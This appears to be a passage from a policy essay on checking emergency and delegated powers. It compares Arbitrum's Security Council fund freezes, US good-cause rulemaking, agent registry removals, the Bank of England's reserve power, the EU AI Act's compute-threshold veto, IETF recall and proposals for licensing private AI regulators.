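Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions cheaply and settles them on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its ARB token govern it as the ArbitrumDAO. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, a software change normally takes at least 42 days. It goes through a week of polling, three days' notice and two weeks of voting, then waits about 18 days so that people who dislike the change can withdraw their money before it takes effect.

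The constitution also creates a Security Council of twelve members, whom token holders elect in two groups of six. If nine agree, the council can make any software change without delay, but only in "a true security emergency", such as when a critical flaw threatens one of the network's chains. It must publish a full report afterwards. For routine changes, it can skip the vote but must still wait the 18 days. The constitution advises against electing more than three people from one organization, since four could block every action.

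Several of the council's emergency actions have been software repairs. In September 2024 it fixed two flaws that could have stopped ordinary users from making transactions. The times in the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) show that a repair in October 2025 took about two hours from the first alert. Another, in May 2026, corrected a flaw in the governance software and took nearly three days. No money was at risk in the last two cases, and the council could in principle have taken the 18-day route. But publishing a repair also reveals the flaw to attackers, which is a good reason not to publish it more than two weeks before it takes effect.

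In April 2026 the council used its power for a quite different purpose. On 18 April, thieves stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a project whose tokens move between blockchains. The project relied on a single verifier, and the thieves got it to approve a false message. About $71 million of this (30,766 ETH, Ethereum's currency) reached an address on Arbitrum that normally only the thieves could control.

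According to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council temporarily replaced the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum. The new version could send an instruction as if it came from any address. The council used it to move the ETH from the thieves' address to one from which only Arbitrum's governance can release it, then restored the old contract. It did all this in a single transaction, so nobody else could use the new function before it was removed.

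The council's notice dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. New York time on 21 April, but it must have happened on 20 April, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. on the 21st. The freeze therefore came more than two days after the theft. One participant in Arbitrum's forum had suggested that a gap of hours would show the arrangement worked well, and that a gap of days would be a reason to revisit it. The council spent some of that time deciding whether to act at all. Travers Smith quotes a council member describing "countless hours" of technical, ethical and political debate. The debate was probably worthwhile, but the council had time for it only because the thieves left the money where it was.

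### The dispute over the frozen money

Most replies on the forum welcomed the freeze, and several also asked for rules on what conditions justified bypassing a vote, whether the authorities had to request the action, and how soon a vote had to follow. One participant, Robby Greenfield, argued that the council had shown it could impersonate any address on the network, a power not inherently limited to recovering stolen funds.

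The council's case is weakest on whether the theft counted as an emergency. Arbitrum's software had worked correctly, and the thieves' transactions were valid under its rules. The flaw was in how Kelp DAO had set up its verification. The constitution gives a critical flaw in the chain as just one example of an emergency, so its wording may well cover the freeze. On that reading, though, almost any large theft would qualify, and the council would have to decide which victims to help.

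There is no ratification in the strict sense either. The council must explain its actions, and token holders can reduce or abolish its powers, but the constitution doesn't require them to vote on whether an emergency action was justified. They vote instead on whether to release the money, which stays frozen if they reject the release, so a voter who thinks the freeze was unjustified can't undo it by voting no.

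The release soon became a legal problem. On 30 April, lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea served the ArbitrumDAO with a notice forbidding it to move the ETH. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, published the text on the forum. The creditors claimed that the money belonged to North Korea, and the notice named the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. Their judgments total about $877 million before interest, roughly twelve times the frozen amount. The creditors had nobody to serve while only the thieves controlled the ETH, but the council's action put it under the control of an organization that a court could reach.

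Token holders still backed sending the ETH to a relief fund for the victims, with 91% in favor, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). A federal judge then allowed a binding vote and a transfer to Aave, the lending service where the thieves had used many of the stolen tokens as collateral. But yyctrader explains in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* that the restriction would still apply to the money after the transfer. The emergency power had kept the money from the thieves within one night, but left the victims of the theft and the creditors to dispute who would receive it.

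The council used this method again on 30 October 2026, after a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It froze 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB tokens, together worth about $31 million at the prices in Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). The problem was again outside Arbitrum, but the trigger fits better because ARB tokens carry votes, and the thief held almost half of the 150 million needed for a quorum on a change to the network's software. A thief used votes to steal from Beanstalk's users, although Arbitrum's waiting periods would have made a similar attack much harder.

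Binance asked for the assets back on 5 November. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the proposal reached quorum on 2 December, two days before voting was due to close, and that a successful vote must be followed by a wait of at least 18 days. The earliest possible release is therefore about 22 December, 53 days after the freeze. Even a freeze that governance can fully reverse may cost the owner a lot. The price of ETH fell from about $2,250 to under $1,600 between early November and early December, which cut the value of the frozen ETH by more than $5 million while nobody could sell it.

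Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that the proposal also promises that Binance will pay the council members' legal costs and liabilities, with no limit or end date. People who take emergency decisions for others need some protection from lawsuits, or few sensible candidates would stand for election. But if the victim provides that protection, the council has a reason to prefer victims who can afford it. A small developer who lost $50,000 couldn't make the same offer. The network would do better to insure its council members before anyone knows who will need their help.

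A council that can move anyone's money may also have to do so on a judge's orders, even when its members think the case falls outside their mandate. Travers Smith describes how the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis, another finance application, to recover stolen assets through a known weakness in its software. The risk of such orders supports Drake's proposal for an agent registry that is technically unable to suspend anyone.

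The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names, takes a middle course. ENS's *Security Council* describes a body that can stop harmful proposals after they pass, such as one that benefits only an attacker, but can't propose or amend anything or freeze a thief's account. Its authority lasts for a limited time. A veto needs a gap between a proposal's approval and the moment it takes effect, so it would not have saved Beanstalk, where the proposal was approved and took effect in a single transaction. The rules also let the council act in the listed situations "or similar cases", which loosens its limits to leave room for emergencies the drafters didn't foresee.

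### How exceptions become routine

Arbitrum's council took at least three emergency actions in 2026, two in response to thefts that began outside the network. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern. The United States has much longer experience with this kind of exception in federal rulemaking.

A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and responds to them when it issues the final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets an agency skip these steps if it has "good cause" to find them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, estimated that agencies issued about 35% of major rules and about 44% of other rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposed rule. Major rules are mostly those with an annual economic effect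 of $100 million or more.

Not all of these rules responded to emergencies. The law exempts some subjects, such as grants and benefits, from the notice requirement, and Congress sometimes orders an agency to act by a date that leaves no time for comments. Agencies cited good cause for 77% of the major rules they issued without notice, or about 27% of all major rules. Good cause covers trivial corrections as well as urgent threats, although such corrections are less likely among major rules.

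Agencies can issue a rule first and ask for comments later, which is a weak form of ratification, but GAO found that they often failed to do even that or didn't respond to the comments. In its sample of 123 major rules issued without prior notice, agencies asked for comments on 77, and for 26 of those they never issued a follow-up or otherwise responded. So for 72 of the 123 rules, nearly 60%, the public either wasn't invited to comment or got no answer. One of the unanswered rules, on health insurance for people with existing illnesses, had drawn more than 4,000 comments. When agencies did respond, they often changed the rule, so the comments they ignored could well have improved others.

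This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Skipping the notice saves an agency months of work, while people who would have commented lose the chance to do so before the rule takes effect. Companies then adjust to the rule, staff move on to other work, and reviewing it doesn't help anyone meet a deadline. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency lacked good cause for skipping the notice, but someone has to bring a case, which is expensive and slow.

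GAO's figures end in 2010, and the good cause exception has since gained a broader use. In April 2025, President Trump directed agencies to repeal regulations they considered clearly unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions, using the exception to skip notice and comment. The administration argued that consultation is unnecessary when the law leaves no choice. That may be true of some regulations, but people would often want to use the comment period to dispute whether a regulation is unlawful.

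An automatic expiry would change these incentives. If a rule issued without notice lapsed after a year, the agency would have to finish the consultation to keep it. ICANN's case suggests that this works for the first deadline and that drafters should also set a deadline for whatever replaces the emergency rule. However, companies may hesitate to invest in complying with a rule that could soon expire.

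### Urgent removals from agent registries

Agent registries have some of these parts and lack others. The MCP registry's trigger is reasonably clear, because its moderation policy lists the grounds for removal, such as malware and spam. Its scope is also modest, because maintainers normally mark an entry as deleted but leave the record available to other software, so that catalogues which copy the registry can learn of the removal. The registry's documentation suggests that these catalogues check for changes about once an hour, so a malicious entry can remain in them for up to an hour after the maintainers delete it.

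However, hiding an entry doesn't remove the server's code. The MCP registry stores descriptions of servers, while the packages are usually in general software registries such as npm or PyPI. Anyone who knows a package's name can still install it. An urgent removal therefore takes at least two decisions by separate organizations, and the MCP maintainers have no power over the package registry's decision.

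PyPI's administrators can quarantine a suspicious project before deciding whether to remove it. Quarantine prevents people from installing the project but keeps its files while someone investigates. PyPI reported in December 2024 that it had quarantined about 140 projects since August, released only one, and removed the others. This suggests that a registry can act quickly on suspicion of malware without hurting many honest developers, at least when experienced staff screen the reports first. The error rate could rise if attackers learned to file convincing complaints about competitors.

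Vulnerable servers are harder to deal with than malicious ones. The MCP registry lets them stay, which is a defensible default because most software has flaws and removing a popular server would disrupt the work of everyone who uses it. But the rule treats a minor flaw that the developer will fix next week the same as a critical flaw in an abandoned server, such as the one for GitHub. A warning before installation would help new users without disconnecting existing ones. It would need a trigger, such as a published critical flaw that the developer has left unfixed for 30 days.

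The Agent Name Service can act more forcefully, since its registration authority can revoke an agent's certificate as well as hide the agent from search. As with the MCP registry, the technical action is much better defined than the authority to take it, because the April draft leaves the monitors' quorum and the appeals process unsettled.

Both registries could borrow ICANN's renewable time limit. One moderator might hide an entry for three days, a second might extend that to 30, and only a public decision with stated reasons could make the removal permanent. If the moderators missed the deadline, a malicious entry could reappear automatically, so confirmed malware would need an exception. For entries that are only suspicious, the deadline would force somebody to finish the investigation.

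| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Scope | Expiry | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN's temporary policies | Threat to stability or security | Two-thirds of the board | Narrow contract rules | 90 days, renewable for up to a year | Permanent policy from the open process |
| Compound's pause, 2021 | Problem with lending | Guardians | Some lending functions, not rewards | Until reversed | None required |
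| Beanstalk's emergencyCommit, 2022 | None | Two-thirds of votes, after 24 hours | Any change or payment | None | None |
| Arbitrum's emergency actions | "True security emergency" | 9 of 12 elected members | Any software change | None | Public report, but no vote on the action itself |
| US rules without notice | Good cause or another legal exemption | The agency | Any rule within its authority | Usually none | Comments afterwards, often optional |
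| MCP registry removals | Malware, spam, illegal content or a broken server | Maintainers, no set number | Mainly hiding the entry | None | Only if the publisher appeals |
| Agent Name Service suppression | Live records that differ from the log | An unspecified number of monitors, then the authority | Hiding the agent from search | Until reversed | Not yet defined |

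## Keeping the fast tier within its mandate

Ratification covers only a few exceptional decisions, after they are made. A fast tier also makes thousands of ordinary decisions that nobody ratifies, and it can stray from its mandate without declaring an emergency. The slow tier therefore needs other ways to hold the fast tier to its instructions, such as setting a measurable goal or giving the job to somebody else.

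People have hardly ever used some of these controls. The threat of using them might be enough, or everybody might know that nobody will carry it out.

| Control | Who can use it | How long it takes | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK inflation target | The government sets it, and the Bank of England must explain large misses | Yearly review | Many letters of explanation since 2007 |
| UK Treasury's reserve power over interest rates | The Treasury, then both Houses of Parliament | Immediate, but lapses after 28 days without approval | Never |
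| Veto on changes to the EU AI Act's technical provisions | European Parliament or Council | Three months, or six if extended | Occasional vetoes under other EU laws |
| IETF leaders' terms | A committee drawn by lot | Usually two years | Every year |
| IETF recall | 20 eligible participants, then a new committee drawn by lot | About six weeks before an investigation can start | One petition, no vote |
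| Independent review at ICANN | Anyone harmed by a breach of its bylaws | Often more than a year | Several cases |
| Withdrawal of a private regulator's license | The government | Depends on the law | Rare among comparable bodies, such as audit firms |

### A target that anyone can check

In May 1997 a new British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, a job that had until then belonged to the chancellor, the finance minister. The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the Bank to keep prices stable and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. The government defines "stable" by setting an inflation target, which was 2.5% a year at first and has been 2% on a different index since December 2003.

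A nine-member Monetary Policy Committee votes on interest rates. The Bank of England describes the original committee as having five members from the Bank and four outsiders appointed by the chancellor. A Treasury observer may speak at meetings but not vote.

If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. The first letter came in April 2007, almost ten years after the system began. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, and the governor kept his job. Much of the rise came from energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, though critics also thought the Bank had raised rates too late. People could see from the missed target that something had gone wrong, but not how much of it was the Bank's fault. The Bank later asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central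 bank, to review its forecasting, and his 2024 report found serious weaknesses, including outdated software.

An agent registry could have a target too, such as hiding 90% of confirmed malware within an hour of the first report. Its moderators could meet that target by hiding everything anyone complained about, so they would also need a limit on wrongful removals. Someone outside the registry would need to measure the results, just as Britain's statistics office, rather than its central bank, calculates inflation. A registry that decides for itself what counts as malware can improve its results by changing the definition.

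### The reserve power

*Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020), a legal study, counts four powers that let the Treasury direct the Bank of England. It treats the reserve power over monetary policy separately from the Treasury's general power to give directions in the public interest, which has not covered interest rates since 1998. To make an order under the reserve power, the Treasury must consult the governor and be satisfied that "extreme economic circumstances" and the public interest require it (Bank of England Act, *Part II Monetary Policy*, 1998). The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and can last at most three months.

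No government has used this power, even during the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic. Tax Research's *Why the Bank of England's independence is just a charade* (2015) argues that none has needed to, because the Bank has always done what the Treasury wants, knowing that the Treasury could otherwise suspend its independence.

Investors' reaction in 1997 counts against this. Britain sells both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds, and the gap between their yields gives a rough measure of the inflation investors expect. After the announcement, which surprised most of them, expected long-term inflation fell by roughly half a percentage point. The chancellor's published letter to the governor had already mentioned the reserve power. If investors had thought the Bank would simply follow orders, they would have had little reason to change their forecasts.

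Using the power would also hurt ministers. They would have to declare an economic emergency in public and win two parliamentary votes within a month, and the government would probably pay more to borrow while they waited. Threatening to use it therefore can't do much to influence an ordinary quarter-point change in rates. The threat may still deter a committee from doing something extreme, but no committee has tried, so there is no evidence either way. The government's more useful controls are the target, which it restates every year, and its appointments to the committee.

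### Whether independence lowers inflation

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known evidence for independent central banks in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They scored 16 rich countries on how free their central banks were from political control, then compared the scores with inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the highest scores and average inflation of about 3% a year. New Zealand, Spain and Italy had some of the lowest scores and averaged more than 7%. The countries with independent banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

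Economists have disputed the cause ever since. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that central bank independence and low inflation both come from a financial sector that dislikes inflation and has the political strength to defend anti-inflation policy. If Posen is right, a country that copied Germany's central bank law without having similar politics would gain little. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997) that independence explained almost none of the difference in inflation between countries once they accounted for other factors, such as openness to trade.

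Timing is also a problem, because Allen (2022), in *Models of Central Banking*, places the rise of the independent model after the general fall in inflation in the 1980s. In countries that adopted the model after inflation fell, independence can't have caused the fall, though it may have helped keep inflation low afterwards.

Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan published two studies in 2010 showing that the estimated effect of central bank independence on inflation depends on the method. One pooled 59 earlier studies and found that independence reduces inflation, even after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. The other used data on more than 100 countries, allowed the effect to differ between them, and found no general relationship.

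The British bond market's reaction is better evidence of causation than any comparison between countries, because British politics and culture didn't change in the week of the announcement. But it is one case, and it measures what investors expected. Independence seems to help somewhat where people believe it will last. Consistent with this, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that in developing countries, a central bank's legal independence did not predict inflation, but how often its governor was replaced did. Likewise, a protocol foundation's mandate means little, however well written, if the foundation's funders can quietly dismiss whoever applies it.

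### A veto on the AI Act's compute threshold

The inflation target controls a fast tier through the results it must achieve, while a veto stops a particular decision before it takes effect. In the EU, for example, a law can let the European Commission change technical provisions by itself through a "delegated act", but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the change by objecting.

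The AI Act uses this approach for the threshold that identifies the most powerful general-purpose models. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A cluster of 10,000 processors, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days. Developers of models above the threshold have extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

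The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from each country, adopts the change and notifies Parliament and the Council, which then have three months to object. Either can extend this by another three months. The change takes effect if neither objects in time, and it can take effect sooner if both say they won't object. An objection needs a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, and it can only reject the whole act, not amend it.

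Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. The revocation takes effect the day after it is published and does not undo changes already in force. The power over the threshold runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the term ends, by about the end of April 2029.

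Vetoes are rare but do happen, including over technical standards. In March 2019 the Commission adopted rules for cars to warn one another of hazards using a form of Wi-Fi. Telecommunications companies and some carmakers preferred a mobile-network standard. Parliament let the rules through in April, but the Council rejected them in July, with 21 countries opposed. Since then, anyone drafting a delegated act has had good reason to consult governments first. Vetoes are therefore rare partly because the threat of one lets governments get a draft changed before they have to reject it.

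With the compute threshold, however, the risk has been that the Commission might not act. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But the Commission still had not committed to a change by April, when *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

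A veto doesn't help when the fast tier fails to act, because there is nothing to reject. Governments can sue the Commission for inaction, and Sweden did so in 2014 after the Commission missed a legal deadline for defining which chemicals disrupt hormones. Sweden won 17 months later, but the definition began to apply only in 2018. A similar case about the compute threshold would be harder to win, because the AI Act requires updates "when necessary" and gives no date. To keep its rules up to date, a slow tier should set a date by which the fast tier must either revise a number or publish its reasons for leaving it unchanged.

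### The Lamfalussy procedure

European financial regulation had separated rules from technical details since 2001, before delegated acts existed. A committee chaired by Alexandre Lamfalussy, a Belgian central banker, had found that EU securities law took too long to make and was too detailed to update. The committee proposed dividing lawmaking into four levels.

| Level | Who acts | What they do |
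|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Agree on the main principles |
| 2 | The Commission, with advice from regulators and a vote by national officials | Add the technical details |
| 3 | National regulators, working together | Agree on guidance so that they apply the rules alike |
| 4 | The Commission | Take action against countries that don't comply |

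The first four laws made in this way each took between 17 and 29 months from proposal to adoption, which was quick for the EU. But companies need detailed rules as well as principles in order to comply. MiFID, a major law on investment services, took five years from proposal to application. The Commission proposed it in November 2002, Parliament and the Council adopted it in April 2004, the Commission completed the main details in August 2006, and the rules applied from November 2007.

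A monitoring group set up by the EU institutions reported in 2007 that the procedure had made lawmaking more flexible and improved consultation. It also found that lawmakers still put too much detail into level 1, which defeated much of the purpose, and that countries adopted the rules late. Cooperation among the regulators at level 3 was weak because their guidance was not binding. After the financial crisis, another expert group, under Jacques de Larosière, judged level 3 more harshly, and in 2011 the EU replaced the regulators' committees with three agencies that had stronger powers.

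Parliament had little control over level 2 at first. It could complain that the Commission had exceeded its powers, but it couldn't reject a measure just because it disagreed with it. So Parliament insisted on sunset clauses in the early laws, under which the Commission's power to add details would end after four years unless lawmakers renewed it. To avoid repeated renewals, the Commission and the Council agreed in 2006 to give Parliament a veto, and lawmakers then removed the clauses. This control clearly had an effect without being used, because the Commission's power would have ended without Parliament's agreement. Unlike ministers who want to use Britain's reserve power, Parliament didn't have to act.

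### Leaders chosen by a committee drawn by lot

A veto works best for a few large decisions. When a body makes hundreds of small ones, controlling who makes them is more practical. For example, members of the IETF's steering group (the IESG) serve two-year terms, and about half of the seats are filled each year.

*IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood) describes how a nominating committee fills seats on these bodies. Experienced participants volunteer to serve on the committee, and one way to qualify is to have attended three of the last five meetings. The committee's chair publishes a numbered list of volunteers and names a future source of random numbers, such as lottery results. A public formula uses those numbers to pick ten volunteers for the committee, so anyone can repeat the draw to check it. No more than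 two of the ten may have the same employer.

The ten voting members then interview candidates and collect confidential comments from the community, including on how current leaders have performed. The rules discourage candidates from campaigning. The Internet Architecture Board must confirm each choice for the IESG, and the whole cycle takes about seven months. The IESG has no term limits, so a good leader can stay, but every leader who wants another term must go back to a committee that nobody could have chosen in advance. IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 IESG Selections* announced the latest cycle's choices for March 2026.

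The lottery makes the committee hard to pack, but not necessarily representative. Companies that send many employees to meetings supply many of the volunteers, and three companies could in principle hold six of the ten votes. But the limit of two members per employer prevents any one company from choosing the leadership.

### What the threat of recall has done

Between appointments, 20 people who would qualify for the nominating committee can petition to recall a leader, again with no more than two from one employer. The IETF's secretariat checks that the signers qualify. The president of the Internet Society then appoints a chair for a recall committee, but may not judge the petition's merits. The committee, newly drawn by lot, investigates, hears from the leader and can remove them with three-quarters of the votes cast.

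If all ten members vote, removal needs eight votes, so two colleagues of the accused can't block it by themselves, but any three members can. The draw would also delay any investigation by about six weeks if the organizers follow the usual steps, which allow 30 days for volunteers, a week's notice of the draw and a week for challenges.

The IETF came closest to a recall in 2012. Marshall Eubanks, who sat on the committee that oversaw the IETF's administration, had stopped attending meetings or answering messages. On 22 October the committee asked whether it could declare his seat vacant. Mike (2012), a participant, replied that existing practice gave it no basis to do so and that it should follow the recall process. Two weeks later, Olafur Gudmundsson submitted a recall petition. When somebody challenged one signature, Gudmundsson added two more and asked people to stop signing, because each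 signature left one fewer person eligible for the recall committee. St.Amour (2012), then the Internet Society's president, said that a chair for the committee would be named shortly. Eubanks had resigned by the end of the month, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2012* (2012), and no recall vote took place.

Klensin (2019) argues in *The recall procedure and shaming* that recall may have worked well without most people noticing. Klensin reports that leaders who behaved badly were occasionally told to stop, resign or face a damaging public procedure, and that they changed their behavior. In one case, someone showed a leader a petition that already had most or all of the necessary signatures. As a long-standing participant, Klensin would probably have known about such cases, but outsiders cannot check them. The Eubanks case is public and fits this account, since the petition achieved in under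 four weeks what months of waiting had not.

Klensin also distinguishes between leaders who misbehave and leaders who disappear. Misconduct is a matter of judgment, so a long, careful investigation suits it. Absence is easy to measure, and a rule declaring a seat vacant after three months would deal with it faster.

Until 2004 a single person could start the recall of an IETF leader. The IETF then raised the number to 20 to prevent frivolous petitions from disrupting its work. Moonesamy and Klensin (2019), in *Revision of the Recall Initiation Model*, called this a very high barrier and proposed ten signatures. They also wanted to let remote participants sign, along with members of the leadership bodies, who are likely to notice a colleague's failings first. In the same week, Rescorla and StJohns (2019), in *Updated Recall Procedures for IETF Leadership*, proposed letting those bodies expel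 their own members. That would be faster, but, as Klensin pointed out, a majority could use it against a dissenter. The Rescorla and StJohns draft expired without becoming a rule.

### Elections and removal in open-source projects

Bucknall and colleagues describe how contributors to Kubernetes, the server software project, elect its steering committee. The project's rules limit any one employer to two of the seven seats. Elections give ordinary contributors a direct vote, which they don't have in the IETF. But elections also favor people who are well known or whose employers have many contributors on the project, which makes the seat limit more important.

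PyTorch's rule for removing its lead maintainer could be the quickest of these procedures, since the few core maintainers already work together and can hold a vote within days. But the process depends entirely on them. Ordinary contributors can't start it, and core maintainers may hesitate to vote against someone they will have to work with if the vote fails. There is no well-known case of the rule being used.

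Even so, a lead who knows that colleagues could remove them has a reason to listen before overruling those colleagues. MCP's leads face no such rule. Fixed terms strain relationships less than recall or removal does, because a committee can thank a leader after two years and choose somebody else without accusing anyone of anything.

### Appeals by a single person

One person can usually file an appeal, whereas an EU veto needs a majority and an IETF recall needs 20 people. Appeals are therefore the most accessible control for a developer after a registry removes their server. But they tend to be slow and to correct one decision at a time.

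Anyone harmed by an ICANN decision that breaches its bylaws can ask independent arbitrators to review it. ICM Registry brought the first case to reach a ruling, after ICANN's board rejected its application to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. ICM filed in June 2008, and in February 2010 the panel found that the board had not applied its own policy neutrally. The ruling was only advisory, but the board approved the domain in March 2011, 33 months after the filing. Reforms in 2016 made such rulings binding.

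ICM could wait for a ruling because the domain it wanted did not exist yet. A small company selling access to an agent would probably have lost its customers long before a ruling came. Registries that want appeals to restrain their moderators need a quick first stage, such as a review within three days by someone not involved in the removal. They should also publish how many removals that reviewer reverses. If a fifth of a moderator's removals fail on appeal, both the moderator and the slow tier can see a pattern that no single case would show.

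### Licensing private regulators

The strongest sanction is to give the work to somebody else. ICANN's community could in theory do this to the IANA operator. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a market built around the same threat.

Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, a government would set the outcomes AI companies must achieve, such as keeping accidents below a maximum rate. It would license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find cheaper or better methods. The government would check whether each regulator's clients were achieving the required outcomes, and suspend or revoke the license of any regulator that fell short. Hadfield and Clark think that governments lack the technical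 staff to write detailed rules for AI quickly enough, but could recruit enough people to supervise a few regulators.

SB 813, a bill that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, adapted the idea. In its original form, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and could have withdrawn a designation if, for example, a certified model caused serious harm. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers of certified models would have gained a defense against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The private bodies would therefore have sold legal protection rather than permission to operate, which is what Hadfield and Clark's regulators would sell, and a developer would naturally look for the cheapest way to get that protection.

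In both versions, companies choose and pay their own regulator, so regulators may compete by being lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides good evidence that this happens, from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid routinely reported false readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to other plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

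This supports the objection, but it also shows that better rules can answer much of it. A government could assign regulators to companies at random or pay the regulators from a common fund. Either change would make Hadfield and Clark's proposal somewhat less appealing, because it would weaken the competition for clients that is supposed to make private regulators innovative. Hadfield and Clark rely more on the government's checks on outcomes, which work only if officials can measure the outcomes.

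Officials can probably judge regulators by their results on common harms, such as fraud by agents, but not on rare disasters. Suppose a careful regulator's clients cause one disaster every 20 years on average, and a lax regulator's clients cause one every ten. The careful regulator has about a 60% chance of a decade without a disaster, and the lax one still has about 35%. Officials who waited for results would often renew a lax regulator's license. Officials would therefore have to use substitutes, such as test results and near misses, and companies can learn to do well on those without becoming safer.

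The threat to revoke a license also weakens when few regulators are left. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, by which time the firm had almost ceased to exist. That same year, prosecutors had a strong criminal case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters, and the firm admitted wrongdoing. The prosecutors settled for $456 million and let KPMG stay in business. Many observers thought they were reluctant to reduce the number of large audit firms from four to three.

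A government that licensed only two AI regulators would face the same difficulty from the start, because if one closed, the other would have to take on all its clients. To keep the threat of revoking a license credible, the government would need several regulators with spare staff, and somebody would have to pay for those staff even in years when no regulator lost its license.

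## Fast decisions that become costly to reverse

A community can replace the people who run a protocol much more easily than it can replace the protocol. Developers build software on the earlier leaders' choices, and much of it may stop working if new leaders change those choices. This is lock-in, in which a choice becomes too hard to change because so many others depend on it.

### Why nobody wants to move first

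Bucknall and colleagues point out that agent protocols have network effects, meaning a protocol becomes more useful to each developer as others adopt it. Ten people who have written MCP servers can agree on a change in one call, but once there are twenty thousand servers, an author who moves alone to a new version loses any users whose software supports only the old one.

Suppose a secure version of a protocol costs each of 1,000 developers $6,000 to adopt, and protects only their exchanges with others who have adopted it. Full protection is worth $10,000 to each developer, and partial protection is worth proportionally less. Upgrading therefore pays only when more than 60% of the others have already done it. At the start none have, so nobody upgrades, even though each developer would gain $4,000 if all 1,000 upgraded together.

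| Situation | Cost of adopting | Cost of not adopting | Share of others needed before adopting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $6,000 | $0 | 60% |
| A free tool does most of the work | $1,000 | $0 | 10% |
| A warning drives customers away from holdouts | $6,000 | $2,000 | 40% |
| Free tool and warning | $1,000 | $2,000 | None |

A government could also force enough developers to adopt that the rest would find it worthwhile. This would take more than 600 developers without a free tool or a warning, but just over 100 with the free tool.

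Real developers differ more than this. A bank would value the protection more than a hobbyist would, and would probably adopt early. Other developers might then follow, or adoption might stop with the banks.

### How the internet added security late

The researchers who built the early internet mostly trusted one another and thought strong barriers would obstruct information sharing without stopping skilled intruders. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It disabled more than 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected. Around the same time, Steve Bellovin showed that the internet's core protocols, TCP/IP, could not verify where a message came from, so an attacker's machine could pose as a trusted one.

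On 1 January 1983 the operators of ARPANET, the American military research network from which the internet grew, permanently switched off its old protocol and left TCP/IP as the only choice. The Defense Department could set a date for the change because it paid for the network, which had only a few hundred hosts. No one could later order a replacement for TCP/IP in the same way.

Governments and large companies later tried to replace TCP/IP with OSI, a rival family of protocols backed by the European Community, national telephone administrations and IBM. OSI's committees negotiated complete specifications before anyone had built them, while universities were already using TCP/IP. By the early 1990s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, many of those committees were coordinating their work by email sent over TCP/IP.

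Web encryption had no such rival, and it still took decades to spread. The browser company Netscape developed the underlying technology in the mid-1990s, and the IETF published the standard for encrypted web pages, HTTPS, in 2000. Shops and banks adopted it for payments because the card industry required it. But in 2017 half of the most popular websites still sent pages unencrypted by default, and most smaller sites did not support encryption. The certificates that sites needed to prove their identity cost money and were difficult to install, even for experts.

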